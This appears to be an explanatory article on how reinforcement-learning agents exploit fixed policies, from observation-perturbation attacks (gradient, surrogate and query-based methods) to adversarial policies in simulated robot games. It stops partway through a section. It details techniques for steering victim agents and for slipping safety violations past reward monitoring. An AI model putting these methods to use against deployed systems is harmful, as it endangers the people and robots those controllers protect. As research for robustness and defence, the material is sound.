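# How agents exploit each other's learned policies by shaping what they observe

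## What does it mean to exploit another agent's policy?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. It often shares its surroundings with other programs or people, and each reacts to what it sees the others do. A program can then learn which of its actions make others react in ways that earn it more reward. *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing* (Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris, 2025) gives an example in which an animal has learned to flee at a screeching noise because the noise usually means a predator. A second animal can screech, wait for the first one to run, and eat the food alone.

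### Agents, policies and games

An *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, here usually a program, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives an *observation* (a camera image, a board position, a line of text), takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number that "defines the goal of the agent" (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions or probabilities of actions. The probability of action $a$ given observation $o$ is written $\pi(a \mid o)$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the agent's expected total reward. The total usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1.

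The standard model of one agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and a reward function. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

With several agents, the model becomes a *Markov game*, which is a kind of stochastic game, as *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses the term. All the agents act at once, the next state depends on all their actions together, and each agent has its own reward. We need only two agents here. Agent 1, the *steering agent*, tries to affect the actions of agent 2, the *target agent*, by shaping what it observes. The transition function is now $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$, the rewards are $R_1$ and $R_2$, and in state $s$ the target observes $O_2(s)$, which may be only part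 of the state.

### A fixed target is part of the environment

Suppose the target has a *fixed policy*, one that no longer changes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Policies* that this is a realistic assumption for trained systems. Where safety matters, engineers normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

In state $s$ the target observes $O_2(s)$ and takes action $a_2$ with probability $\pi_2(a_2 \mid O_2(s))$. Since $\pi_2$ is fixed, that probability is just a number attached to the state. From the steering agent's side it works like the roll of a loaded die, and the steering agent can average over it as it would average over any other source of chance:

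$$T_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid O_2(s))\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

$$\bar R_1(s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid O_2(s)) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, R_1(s, a_1, a_2, s')$$

The target's action no longer appears on the left-hand side of either line, so the two lines define the transition and reward functions of a single-agent Markov decision process. Any policy of the steering agent earns as much in this one-agent problem as in the original game against this target, so the best policy in one is also the best in the other. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states as a proposition in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the optimal policy of the reduced problem is a *best response*, the policy that earns most against the given policies of the other agents.

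The steering happens inside $T_1$, because the steering agent's action affects the next state, which determines what the target observes and therefore the probabilities of the target's actions. A learning method that only tries to raise reward will learn to use this influence if doing so raises reward, even if it has no concept of an observation or of another agent. As Gleave and colleagues point out, an attacker who cannot read the target's policy does not know $T_1$, even if they know the rules of the game perfectly. Learning from trials is the standard way to deal with unknown dynamics, and it requires only *black-box access*, which means observing what the target does without access to its weights (the numbers in a neural network that training sets).

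### The guard and the intruder

A guard stands before two doorways, left and right. An intruder leans to one side. Then the guard steps in front of one doorway while, at the same moment, the intruder runs for one. The intruder wins if its doorway is open; otherwise, the guard wins.

The guard has a fixed policy. When the intruder leans left or right, the guard steps in that direction with probability 0.9. A guard could easily learn a policy like this if it had met only intruders who ran the way they leaned, and it would stop 90% of them.

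The intruder now faces a one-agent problem with two decisions, which way to lean and which way to run. After a left lean, the guard steps left 90% of the time, so running right wins 90% of the time and running left wins 10%. After a right lean, these win rates are swapped. The best policy is therefore to lean one way and run the other. An intruder that knew none of these probabilities could still find this policy by trying each of the four combinations of lean and run a hundred times. It would win about 90 times with each combination that used opposite directions and about 10 times with each of the others.

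Every intruder wins 50% of the time against a guard that ignores the lean and picks a doorway by coin toss. Likewise, an intruder that runs left or right by coin toss, regardless of its lean, wins 50% of the time against every guard. Neither of these two can do better by changing its policy while the other keeps its own, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*. The game is *zero-sum*, since one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same result, the *value* of the game, and a player that follows an equilibrium policy can expect at least its share of that value against any opponent. Here the value is a 50% win rate for the intruder. Apart from the lean, the game is matching pennies, the textbook case that Garrido-Merchán uses to show that an equilibrium may require random play.

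*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define it for a single policy as the amount that a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value of the game. If $J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is what agent 1 can expect to earn and $v_1$ is its value, then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_2) = \max_{\pi_1} J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) - v_1 .$$

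The shortfall is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ for the first guard and 0 for the coin-tossing guard. Some authors, including Murphy, average the shortfall over both players instead. If the first guard is paired with the coin-tossing intruder, the shortfalls are 0.4 and 0, which average to 0.2. This difference in convention alone can make published figures for the same policy differ by a factor of two.

The coin-tossing guard is safe, but it stops only half of the honest intruders (those who run the way they lean), while the first guard stopped 90%. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modelling opponents in poker-like games, describes the same tradeoff for equilibrium play in general, which is safe but wins less than it could against an opponent with systematic flaws.

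Exploiting another agent also leaves the exploiter open to exploitation. The intruder that always leans left and runs right never wins against a guard that has caught on and steps right. It could hedge by running right only three times in four. This would lower its win rate against the first guard from 90% to 70%, halving its gain over the value, and would also halve its own exploitability, from 0.5 to 0.25. In richer games, hedging can reduce exploitability much more for a similar loss of gain. Li and Huang computed such hedged responses in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. Against one opponent with many small deviations from equilibrium, a hedged response captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

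A strong policy can still be highly exploitable. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the maximum exploitability, but they differ in how hard it is to find a winning line of play. The paper proposes measuring this difficulty by how much training an exploiter needs.

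All of this depends on the game being zero-sum. Gleave and colleagues restrict their experiments to such games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a partly collaborative activity like driving. For example, a driver who brakes for a car that cuts in is being exploited, but braking is still the right choice.

### How well learning finds a best response

The reduction is exact, but the resulting problem can still be hard. Timbers and colleagues tested how close a learned exploiter comes to the best possible one in games small enough to solve for it exactly. They fixed one player's policy and trained a second player against it, using a combination of search and reinforcement learning. Against a Leduc poker agent that had also been trained by reinforcement learning, their neural-network exploiter reached 4.46 out of a possible 4.78 (both figures are sums over the two seats). In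 Liar's Dice, it reached 1.53 out of 1.58. Ordinary matches gave a poor idea of how badly the Leduc agent could lose, since it lost only 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium opponent that was not trying to exploit it.

In these experiments, the exploiter's search could consult the target's policy directly, which is more than black-box access. The exploiter also sometimes fell well short of the maximum winnings. Against a poker player that simply calls every bet, it found 69% of the possible winnings, while an older method built on poker-specific rules found 99%. A learned exploiter therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, and when it fails to beat a policy, a better exploiter may still exist.

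Targets with memory are harder to exploit. If the guard's step depends on the last five leans, the reduction still works, but the state has to include the contents of the guard's memory. Garrido-Merchán's proposition covers this case, and also the case where the steering agent cannot see that memory. The agent then faces a *partially observable* problem, in which it has to infer part of the state from what has happened so far. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that even in a game of constant size, a fixed opponent whose policy depends on history can force a learner into losses that grow exponentially with the length of an episode. For example, if a guard steps aside only after one secret sequence of 20 leans, the intruder may have to try about a million sequences.

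The reduction fails when the target is learning, because $\pi_2$ in the sums above then changes from one episode to the next, and the steering agent's environment changes with it.

### Two things a steering agent can be trained to do

The usual objective is the steering agent's own payoff:

$$J_{\text{payoff}}(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_1(s_t, a_{1,t}, a_{2,t}, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The alternative is to name a *chosen action* $a^*$ and reward the steering agent each time the target takes it:

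$$J_{\text{action}}(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[a_{2,t} = a^*]\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Both objectives lead to a one-agent problem of the same form, and only the reward differs.

Let the chosen action be "step left". An intruder trained on $J_{\text{action}}$ learns to lean left and scores 0.9. Its score doesn't depend on where it runs afterwards, and if it runs left it loses nine times out of ten. Inducing the action helps only an agent that makes use of it. The best lean can also differ between the two objectives. Suppose that a deeper lean raises the chance of the guard's stepping left to 0.95 but leaves the intruder off balance, so that it reaches an open doorway only 90% of the time. The deep lean scores higher on $J_{\text{action}}$, at 0.95 against 0.9, but the shallow lean scores higher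 on $J_{\text{payoff}}$, at 0.9 against about 0.86. The same behaviour maximises both objectives when inducing the action has no drawback for the steering agent, the payoff rises with how often the target takes the action, and the steering agent already plays the right follow-up.

A related gap appears in attacks that only try to push a target's behaviour as far as possible from normal. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) notes that a larger deviation in the victim's actions need not be a strategically worse one. (*Victim* is the usual word for a target that is harmed, and *adversary* for a steering agent with a hostile aim.) Some attacks use one component to choose a harmful action and another to induce it. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), the first component learns which member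 of a team to mislead, and into which action, to lower the team's performance. The second alters that member's observation until its policy outputs the chosen action.

Neither objective alone shows that steering took place. A third guard might step left 90% of the time *whatever* the intruder does. Its exploitability is 0.4, the same as the first guard's, and an intruder that leans left and runs right does equally well against both, but the lean has no effect on the third guard. The better test of steering is how much the probability of the chosen action changes when the input changes. For the first guard, it goes from 0.1 to 0.9, while for the third it stays the same. In *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, Cope and McBurney (2024) write a speaker's expected payoff from a message $m$ as a sum over the listener's actions, each weighted by the probability that the listener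 takes it on hearing $m$. If those probabilities are the same for every message, the speaker's choice of message makes no difference.

### Inputs, force, rewards and weights

An intruder could also shove the guard to the left-hand doorway, bribe it to go there, or rewrite its software, all of which are cruder than leaning.

The lean changes the observation $O_2(s)$ but not the guard's policy, body or rewards. An attacker can change a target's observations by acting in its view, sending it messages or tampering with its sensor data. A shove acts on the transition function, so the guard may choose to step right and still end up on the left. Attacks on software can work in a similar way. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) trains an adversary to perturb the actions of an already trained policy and so drive it towards a goal of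 the adversary's choosing.

In a physical game, an agent may gain an advantage both by physically interfering with its target and by shaping what the target observes. Researchers can't separate these effects from the win rate alone, but they can test for the second by freezing the part of the target's input that shows the other agent, leaving everything else unchanged, and replaying the game. If the advantage disappears, it came through the observation. Gleave and colleagues ran this test on simulated robots.

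*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes from economics a distinction between influencing others by providing tangible goods and influencing them by providing information. A bribe is a tangible good and changes the other agent's rewards, $R_2$. The distinction matters more than usual for a frozen policy, which was shaped by rewards during training but no longer responds to changes in them. If the frozen guard is offered money, it moves wherever its policy sends it when it observes a hand with money in it, so the bribe acts only as an input. An agent that is still learning does respond to altered rewards. It can also learn to ignore information that does not serve it, which Lin and colleagues name as one of the two main difficulties of their problem.

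An attacker who changes the other agent's policy, $\pi_2$, is no longer exploiting a fixed policy. Changing it requires access to the weights or influence over the training that sets them. An attacker can influence training through behaviour alone. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an attacker controls the behaviour of a learning agent's partner to make the learner adopt a policy the attacker chose in advance.

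### When the target loses and when it gains

The target does not have to lose, although it has in everything described so far. Its reward $R_2$ does not appear in either formula of the reduction or in either objective, so a steering agent solves the same kind of problem whether the induced action harms the target or helps it.

If a colleague replaces the intruder, the guard's policy stays the same, but both agents now earn a reward if they pass through different doorways and nothing if they collide. When the colleague picks its doorway by a coin toss, both succeed 50% of the time. When it leans left and goes right, both succeed 90% of the time, because the lean induces the same step from the guard as the intruder's did.

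Spiegel and colleagues simulate agents that learn to induce actions in one another by drawing pictures. They call the induced actions "selfish or mutually-advantageous". In the selfish case, the steering agent gains from the induced action and the target loses, while in the mutually advantageous case both gain.

Gain and loss need a baseline, and the natural one is what each agent would have earned without the steering. The choice of baseline can affect the result. Against the false lean, the guard does 40 percentage points worse than against an intruder that tosses a coin, and 80 points worse than against the honest intruders it was used to. The guard loses either way here, but where the two agents' interests partly overlap, a different baseline can turn a loss into a gain. Averages can also hide large losses, since a target may gain overall from responding to a signal over a thousand episodes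 and still lose badly in the few where the signal is false.

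## How does an agent find inputs that produce a chosen action?

The intruder could influence the guard only by leaning. Suppose it could instead edit the guard's camera image before it reaches the guard's policy. This is the simplest setting for steering, because the steering agent no longer has to move physically to produce the observation it wants. Most research on this setting assumes an adversary and a victim.

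Let $o$ be the true observation, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and let $\delta$ be the adversary's edit, with one entry $\delta_i$ for each number. To get the chosen action $a^*$, the adversary solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \pi_2(a^* \mid o + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The result, $o + \delta$, is an *adversarial input*. Without the limit $\epsilon$, the problem would be trivial because the adversary could replace the whole image with one in which the chosen action is obviously right. A person or a detector monitoring the camera feed would probably notice such a replacement.

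To control a whole behaviour, the adversary needs a rule $g$ that supplies an edit for every observation. It looks for the rule that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_1(s_t, a_{2,t})\Big], \qquad a_{2,t} \sim \pi_2(\,\cdot \mid o_t + g(o_t)),$$

where $R_1$ can be any reward the adversary likes. If $R_1$ is 1 whenever the victim takes $a^*$ and 0 otherwise, this is the objective $J_{\text{action}}$ from the previous section.

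### Why small edits can be enough

For example, a policy might have two actions and 100 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, then adds the results and a constant to get a score $z$, called the *logit*. It takes the chosen action with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For the current observation, the logit is $-1$, so the probability is 0.27.

The adversary does best to raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one, each by the full $\epsilon$. Each change adds $0.1\epsilon$ to the logit, so all 100 add $10\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the logit rises to 0 and the probability to 0.50. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the logit rises to 2 and the probability to 0.88. If the adversary can change only ten of the inputs, changing each by 0.3 adds 0.3 to the logit, and the probability rises to only 0.33.

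The direction of each change matters as much as the number of inputs. If the adversary moves all 100 inputs by 0.3 but picks each direction at random, most of the changes cancel out. The logit typically shifts up or down by about 0.3, which leaves the probability at roughly 0.21 to 0.33.

Real image inputs are much larger. A standard policy for Atari video games receives four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. In a linear policy of that size with the same weights, moving each number by 0.001 would add 2.8 to the logit and raise the probability from 0.27 to 0.86.

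### Following the gradient of a known policy

Neural networks are not linear, but an adversary with *white-box access*, meaning knowledge of the weights, can treat one as linear close to the present observation. It computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the (log) probability of the chosen action changes with each input, and moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the helpful direction:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_o \log \pi_2(a^* \mid o)\big).$$

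This is the targeted form of the *fast gradient sign method*, which researchers first developed to fool image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the untargeted form to policies trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. They wanted only to lower the score, so they pushed each policy away from its preferred action without choosing a replacement.

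Deep Q-learning, one of the three algorithms, trains a network to estimate the value of each action, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. A tiny edit to the input usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang, Papernot and colleagues therefore converted the estimates into probabilities when they computed the edit, while the victim still took the action with the highest estimate.

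On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, edits of at most 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more in many cases. The edited image looks exactly like the original, because edits that small disappear when a computer stores the image in the usual 8-bit format, whose brightness levels are about 0.004 apart. An 8-bit camera feed would lose the edits for the same reason, so the adversary would have to write directly to the numbers that enter the network.

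If the limit applies to the total change rather than to each pixel, the best edit alters a few pixels by a large amount. In one example from Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the edit drew a fake ball below the real one, and the victim missed the real ball.

A single gradient step can fail to produce the chosen action because the network is only roughly linear. Iterative methods take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and keep the input within $\epsilon$ of the original. They find more effective edits but need many passes through the network, which can be too slow when the victim acts several times a second.

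### Practising on a surrogate model

An adversary without access to the victim's weights can train a *surrogate model* to do the same task, use it to compute changes to an input, and apply those changes to the victim's input. This method relies on *transfer*, the tendency of an input that fools one network to fool another trained for the same task. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), most black-box versions of gradient attacks start by imitating the victim.

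Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested whether edits computed on one policy also work on another trained on the same game, without training any policy to imitate the victim. Edits computed on a policy trained with the victim's algorithm lowered the victim's score less than edits computed on the victim itself, and edits computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm lowered it less still. In most games, even these lowered the score significantly.

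*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) measured how transfer depends on the amount of observation. The victims played CartPole, a game where the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The surrogate learned from a record of the victim's play and from practice in its own copy of the game. Against a victim trained by deep Q-learning, the surrogate's edits changed the victim's action an average of 3.3 times per 500-step episode after 1,000 recorded steps, 78 times after 2,500, and 175 times after 5,000. Even the best surrogate's edits therefore changed the action in only about a third of the steps. Because CartPole has only two actions, changing the victim's action is the same as choosing it.

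*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons why transfer often fails. The surrogate's gradients may not match how the victim decides, and the edits may overfit to quirks that only the surrogate has.

Surrogates have still become quite effective with very little information. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks controllers trained to respect safety limits. For each victim, the adversary has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching environment to practise in, but makes no trial queries. It trains three models: a surrogate policy, a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action, and a model that scores how far an observation departs from those in the safe recordings. It then follows the gradient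 through all three to look for a change to the observation that would make the surrogate choose an action that raises the predicted score.

In tests on a small wheeled robot, the edits drove it off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs, while random edits with the same limit never did so in 5 runs. The attack succeeded in all 5 runs when it used the victim's own gradients instead of the surrogate's. In simulation, across 11 pairs of policies, recordings of a different policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim.

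The attack in this work only had to cause any safety violation, which is easier than producing one particular action. Random edits also matched or beat it in 3 of 15 simulated conditions. But the damage could be hard to notice for an operator who tracked only the reward. In a driving simulator, the victim's reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 under the largest edits, while the time it spent over the speed limit rose from almost nothing to about 12 steps per episode.

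According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an adversary needs either the training environment or a record that pairs the victim's observations with its actions to build a surrogate. Observations alone are easier to get, but they are not enough to learn an imitation of the victim.

### Learning from the target's actions alone

The adversary can also use reinforcement learning to find good edits by trial and error on the victim itself. If the victim is frozen, this is again a one-agent problem, in which each edit is an action. The adversary doesn't need to know the victim's weights, but it needs a working copy that it can test on a great many inputs. Such a copy may be easier or harder to get than a set of recordings, depending on the system. For example, a company might sell copies of a robot but keep its driving logs private,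 or it might publish the logs without selling the robot.

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) explain in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an adversary whose goal differs from the victim's has to learn by trial and error which actions serve its goal. Querying the victim's network does not reveal those actions, because the network encodes which actions serve the victim's goal.

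Altering a victim's actions is harder in one respect than altering its observations, because the victim still sees the true state of the world and can correct its course at the next step. In a simulated navigation task, an action-altering adversary that saw only the victim's actions and the distance to its own goal brought the victim to that goal about 11 times per 1,000-step episode. An adversary that also saw the victim's observations did so only about 6 times. The extra information seems to have made learning harder, since four of five training runs reached high rewards without it and only two of five with it.

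Trial and error takes many trials when the observation is an image, because the adversary has to set thousands of pixels at every step. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of trials by training four networks. The first estimates how much reward the victim will go on to collect under attack. The second generates edits that lower this estimate, and the third penalises edits that make the image look unnatural. The fourth learns to simulate the environment, so that the adversary can do part of its practice in simulation. After training, the second network produces edits without querying the victim.

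With edits of at most 8/255 per pixel, a simulated running robot scored 1.6 under this attack, compared with 150.7 under a standard iterative gradient attack that had full access to the weights. The gradient attack was probably weaker because it optimized for a large immediate change in the victim's output, while the generator optimized for low reward over the whole episode. If so, the better objective mattered more than access to the weights. Most of the experiments only lowered the victim's reward, but the paper also reports targeted attacks that push a single component of the victim's action into a chosen range.

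### From one action to a whole behaviour

Steering an agent to a particular place usually takes many actions in a row, and small failure rates compound. If each edit works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the adversary gets all 40 steps of a plan right 67% of the time, compared with 0.15% if each edit works 85% of the time. So the adversary needs either very reliable control or a way to recover from failed edits.

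Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built in recovery. Their "enchanting attack" lures the victim to a state that the adversary has chosen:

1. A video-prediction network, trained on footage of the game, predicts the image that would follow any given series of actions.
2. A planner samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the chosen state, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats.
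3. The adversary uses an iterative white-box method to find an edit that makes the victim take the first action of the best sequence.
4. After the victim has acted, the adversary makes a new plan from wherever the game now stands.

In three of five Atari games, the victim reached the chosen state more than 70% of the time when that state was less than 40 steps away. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate. In those two games, the attack was limited by how well the adversary could predict the environment rather than by how well it could control the victim. The researchers generated the chosen states by playing random actions from the starting point, so every state was reachable, but the experiment did not test whether the adversary could cause a specific disaster.

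The same paper shows that an adversary trying only to lower the victim's score can leave most observations unchanged. In Pong, for example, the direction the paddle moves makes no difference while the ball is far away. The adversary can identify when the choice of action matters by checking for a large gap between the victim's probabilities for its most and least preferred actions, and edit the image only then. On average, editing a quarter of the time steps lowered the score as much as editing all of them.

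Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, gave the victim a new long-term goal instead of a destination. They placed a second network in front of a frozen Pong player to edit every image before the player saw it. They then trained the two networks as a single player, changing only the front network's weights, on a new reward of one point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen. The front network learned edits that made the frozen player earn this reward.

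The eight victims hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames on their own, but with the front network in place they hit it about as often as players trained from scratch for that goal. The method requires white-box access during training, the training environment, and a victim that stays fixed. The edits were faintly visible, though not enough to hinder a human player.

For comparison, Tretschk and colleagues also tried a two-part adversary, in which one policy chose the action and the fast gradient sign method induced it. Five of the victims, which they had trained themselves, took the chosen action 86–95% of the time, and the two-part adversary did about as well against them as the front network. The other three victims, which had trained for longer, took the chosen action 49–61% of the time, and the two-part adversary did much worse against them than the front network.

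Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, wanted a victim to follow any policy the adversary cares to supply, in real time. They prepared a single edit, or *mask*, for each possible action in advance. Each mask $\delta_a$ has to work on any image, so they chose it to maximise the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\log \pi_2(a \mid o + \delta_a)\big] \quad \text{with every entry of } \delta_a \text{ smaller than } \epsilon,$$

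over 10,000 observations from the victim's own play, with a further term to keep the mask faint. During the game, the adversary's policy looks at the screen and picks an action, and the adversary adds the matching mask to the image. It needs read access to the weights to compute the masks but does no further optimisation during play. It also edits only the newest image, and leaves alone the three earlier ones that the victim holds in memory.

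The victims were players trained by deep Q-learning, and the attack tried to make them copy a stronger player's policy. A victim whose score rose to the stronger player's level was probably copying its whole behaviour, not just a few actions. With a large enough $\epsilon$, the masks produced the intended action more than 99% of the time and the victim's score matched the stronger player's. At a weaker setting, they produced it 85% of the time and the score stayed below that level. The fast gradient sign method, limited to the newest image, produced the intended action at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders, and the victim's score did not match the stronger player's in any of the three games.

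The method also worked on an untrained network with random weights. In that case, all the skill came from the adversary's policy, and the victim did little more than turn the adversary's inputs into actions. This kind of control therefore doesn't require the victim to have learned a useful response that the adversary can trigger, such as the guard's response to a lean.

Hussenot and colleagues also report preliminary black-box results. They computed 100 candidate masks per action on four surrogate networks, mixing the networks' outputs in random proportions to discourage overfitting, and then queried the victim to pick the best. This worked less well than the white-box version. They expect edits that produce one specific action to be harder to transfer than edits that merely cause a mistake.

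Some behaviours are easier to recognise than to define with a reward or a ready-made policy. In *RAT* (2024), the adversary learns which behaviour to aim for from preference labels, which mark the better of two examples. It trains an "intention policy" that behaves in the preferred way, then learns edits to the victim's observations that make the victim act as the intention policy would. An attack counts as successful if the task's object ends up within a small distance of its goal position.

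An adversary may also be able to demonstrate the behaviour it wants. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) identify the need for white-box access as a limitation of earlier attacks that target a behaviour. Their adversary uses imitation learning to find edits to the victim's observations that make it reproduce the demonstrations, with only limited access to the victim's policy. Fan and colleagues note that the victim still has to take part in the training. Their own attack avoids this, but it aims at safety violations in general rather than a behaviour the adversary chooses.

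### Who can edit another agent's sensors?

All of these methods assume that the adversary can directly edit the victim's input or, in Lee and colleagues' method, its output. Gleave and colleagues object that agents in the real world, including people, can change what another agent observes only through their own actions. The objection is strongest against faint edits spread over thousands of pixels, because no movement of a robot's arm will brighten one pixel of another robot's camera image by 0.001 and darken the pixel next to it.

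Experiments on physical robots have not removed the difficulty. Fan and colleagues assumed that the adversary had already broken into the robot's perception software. They edited a list of 130 numbers, made up of a compressed camera image and two motion readings, and did not try to fool the camera itself. An adversary with that much access might be able to command the motors directly. Many robots also combine several sensors. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which studies tampering with a robot's training data, points out that an attacker may control what the camera sees but not the readings of a laser range finder.

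These attacks show how much the victim's actions can change when its input changes only slightly. They are less informative about what another agent could achieve by ordinary behaviour, because an agent moving in view of the victim affects only some of the victim's inputs but can change those by a large amount, as the fake ball did in Pong. In the linear example, moving ten inputs by 0.3 each raised the probability of the chosen action only from 0.27 to 0.33. Moving them by 3 each would raise it to 0.88.

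## Can an agent do this through its behaviour alone?

Gleave and colleagues tested whether an agent can steer another without access to the other's sensors. They trained adversaries in simulated robot games against victims whose policies were fixed. The adversaries could change what a victim observed only through their own actions, and some won most of their games without ever standing up.

### Winning from the floor

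The games ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each player observed the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and the positions of its opponent's joints. There were four games:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a human-shaped runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker with the same body wins if the runner fails.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The kicker wins by putting the ball between the posts, and otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed near the goal.
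- In Sumo Humans, two human-shaped robots share a round arena, and a player wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged bodies.

The victims came from an earlier research project and had learned by *self-play*, training against current or past copies of the players. Each had faced randomly chosen older versions of its opponent for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, which was meant to make it robust. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. This is the objective $J_{\text{payoff}}$ from the first section. The reward had no term for what the victim saw or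 did.

In You Shall Not Pass, the best of five adversaries won 86% of 1,000 games against the runner, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker trained through self-play. The adversary lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the adversaries also stayed on the ground, and they beat most victims more often than ordinary opponents did.

In Sumo Humans, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary could not win by lying down. Instead, it learned to kneel in the centre in a stable pose. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won. It did poorly in Sumo Ants.

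### Why the victims lost

Gleave and colleagues then ran the test described in the first section, freezing the runner's view of the blocker at a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary. But blinding hurt the runner against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games, up from 47%. The runner had therefore learned to use its view of the blocker well, and the adversary won by exploiting the runner's reliance on it. The pattern was similar but less clear in the other games.

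An ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by having more information, since it can ignore whatever doesn't help. A trained policy can do worse, because it has learned responses that work against its training opponents and will keep using them against an opponent for which they are wrong.

The blinding test also shows that these players have no single ranking, because the sighted runner does better than the blinded one against an ordinary blocker but far worse against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues therefore warn against relying on self-play, which assumes that a player who beats stronger and stronger opponents is improving against everyone.

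Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar behaviour would make the victim lose, using two other strange opponents, one that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to beat the victim there. The control is less informative in Kick and Defend, where these opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, because a goalkeeper can do nothing and still win when the kicker misses.

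The researchers also recorded the victims' *activations*, the values that a network computes in its intermediate layers, over 20,000 time steps of play against an ordinary opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these values and used it to score how typical the activations were when the victim faced other opponents. The adversary produced the least typical activations, but the random opponent produced activations that were only slightly more typical. Since the random opponent almost never won in three of the games, unusual activations alone cannot explain the losses. The losses must also depend on which unusual activations the opponent produces, and the analysis does not identify what is special about the ones the adversary produces.

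Gleave and colleagues also hypothesised that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of its input. In Sumo Humans, the victim observes 24 numbers describing the positions of its opponent's joints, compared with 15 in Sumo Ants. The adversaries won far less often in Sumo Ants, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also fits the linear example in the previous section, where the adversary gained more influence by changing more inputs. But the comparison involves only two kinds of body, which also differ in other ways. For instance, a four-legged robot is harder to topple, which could explain the result just as well. A cleaner test would keep the body the same and hide some of the opponent's joints from the victim.

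### Modelling the victim

The 86% win rate has not proved typical. In 2021, Wu, Guo and colleagues ran the same method on You Shall Not Pass from eight random starting points in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the adversaries' average win rate levelled off just above 50%. They attribute the difference to the choice of starting points. Part of it probably arises because the 86% was the best of five runs rather than an average.

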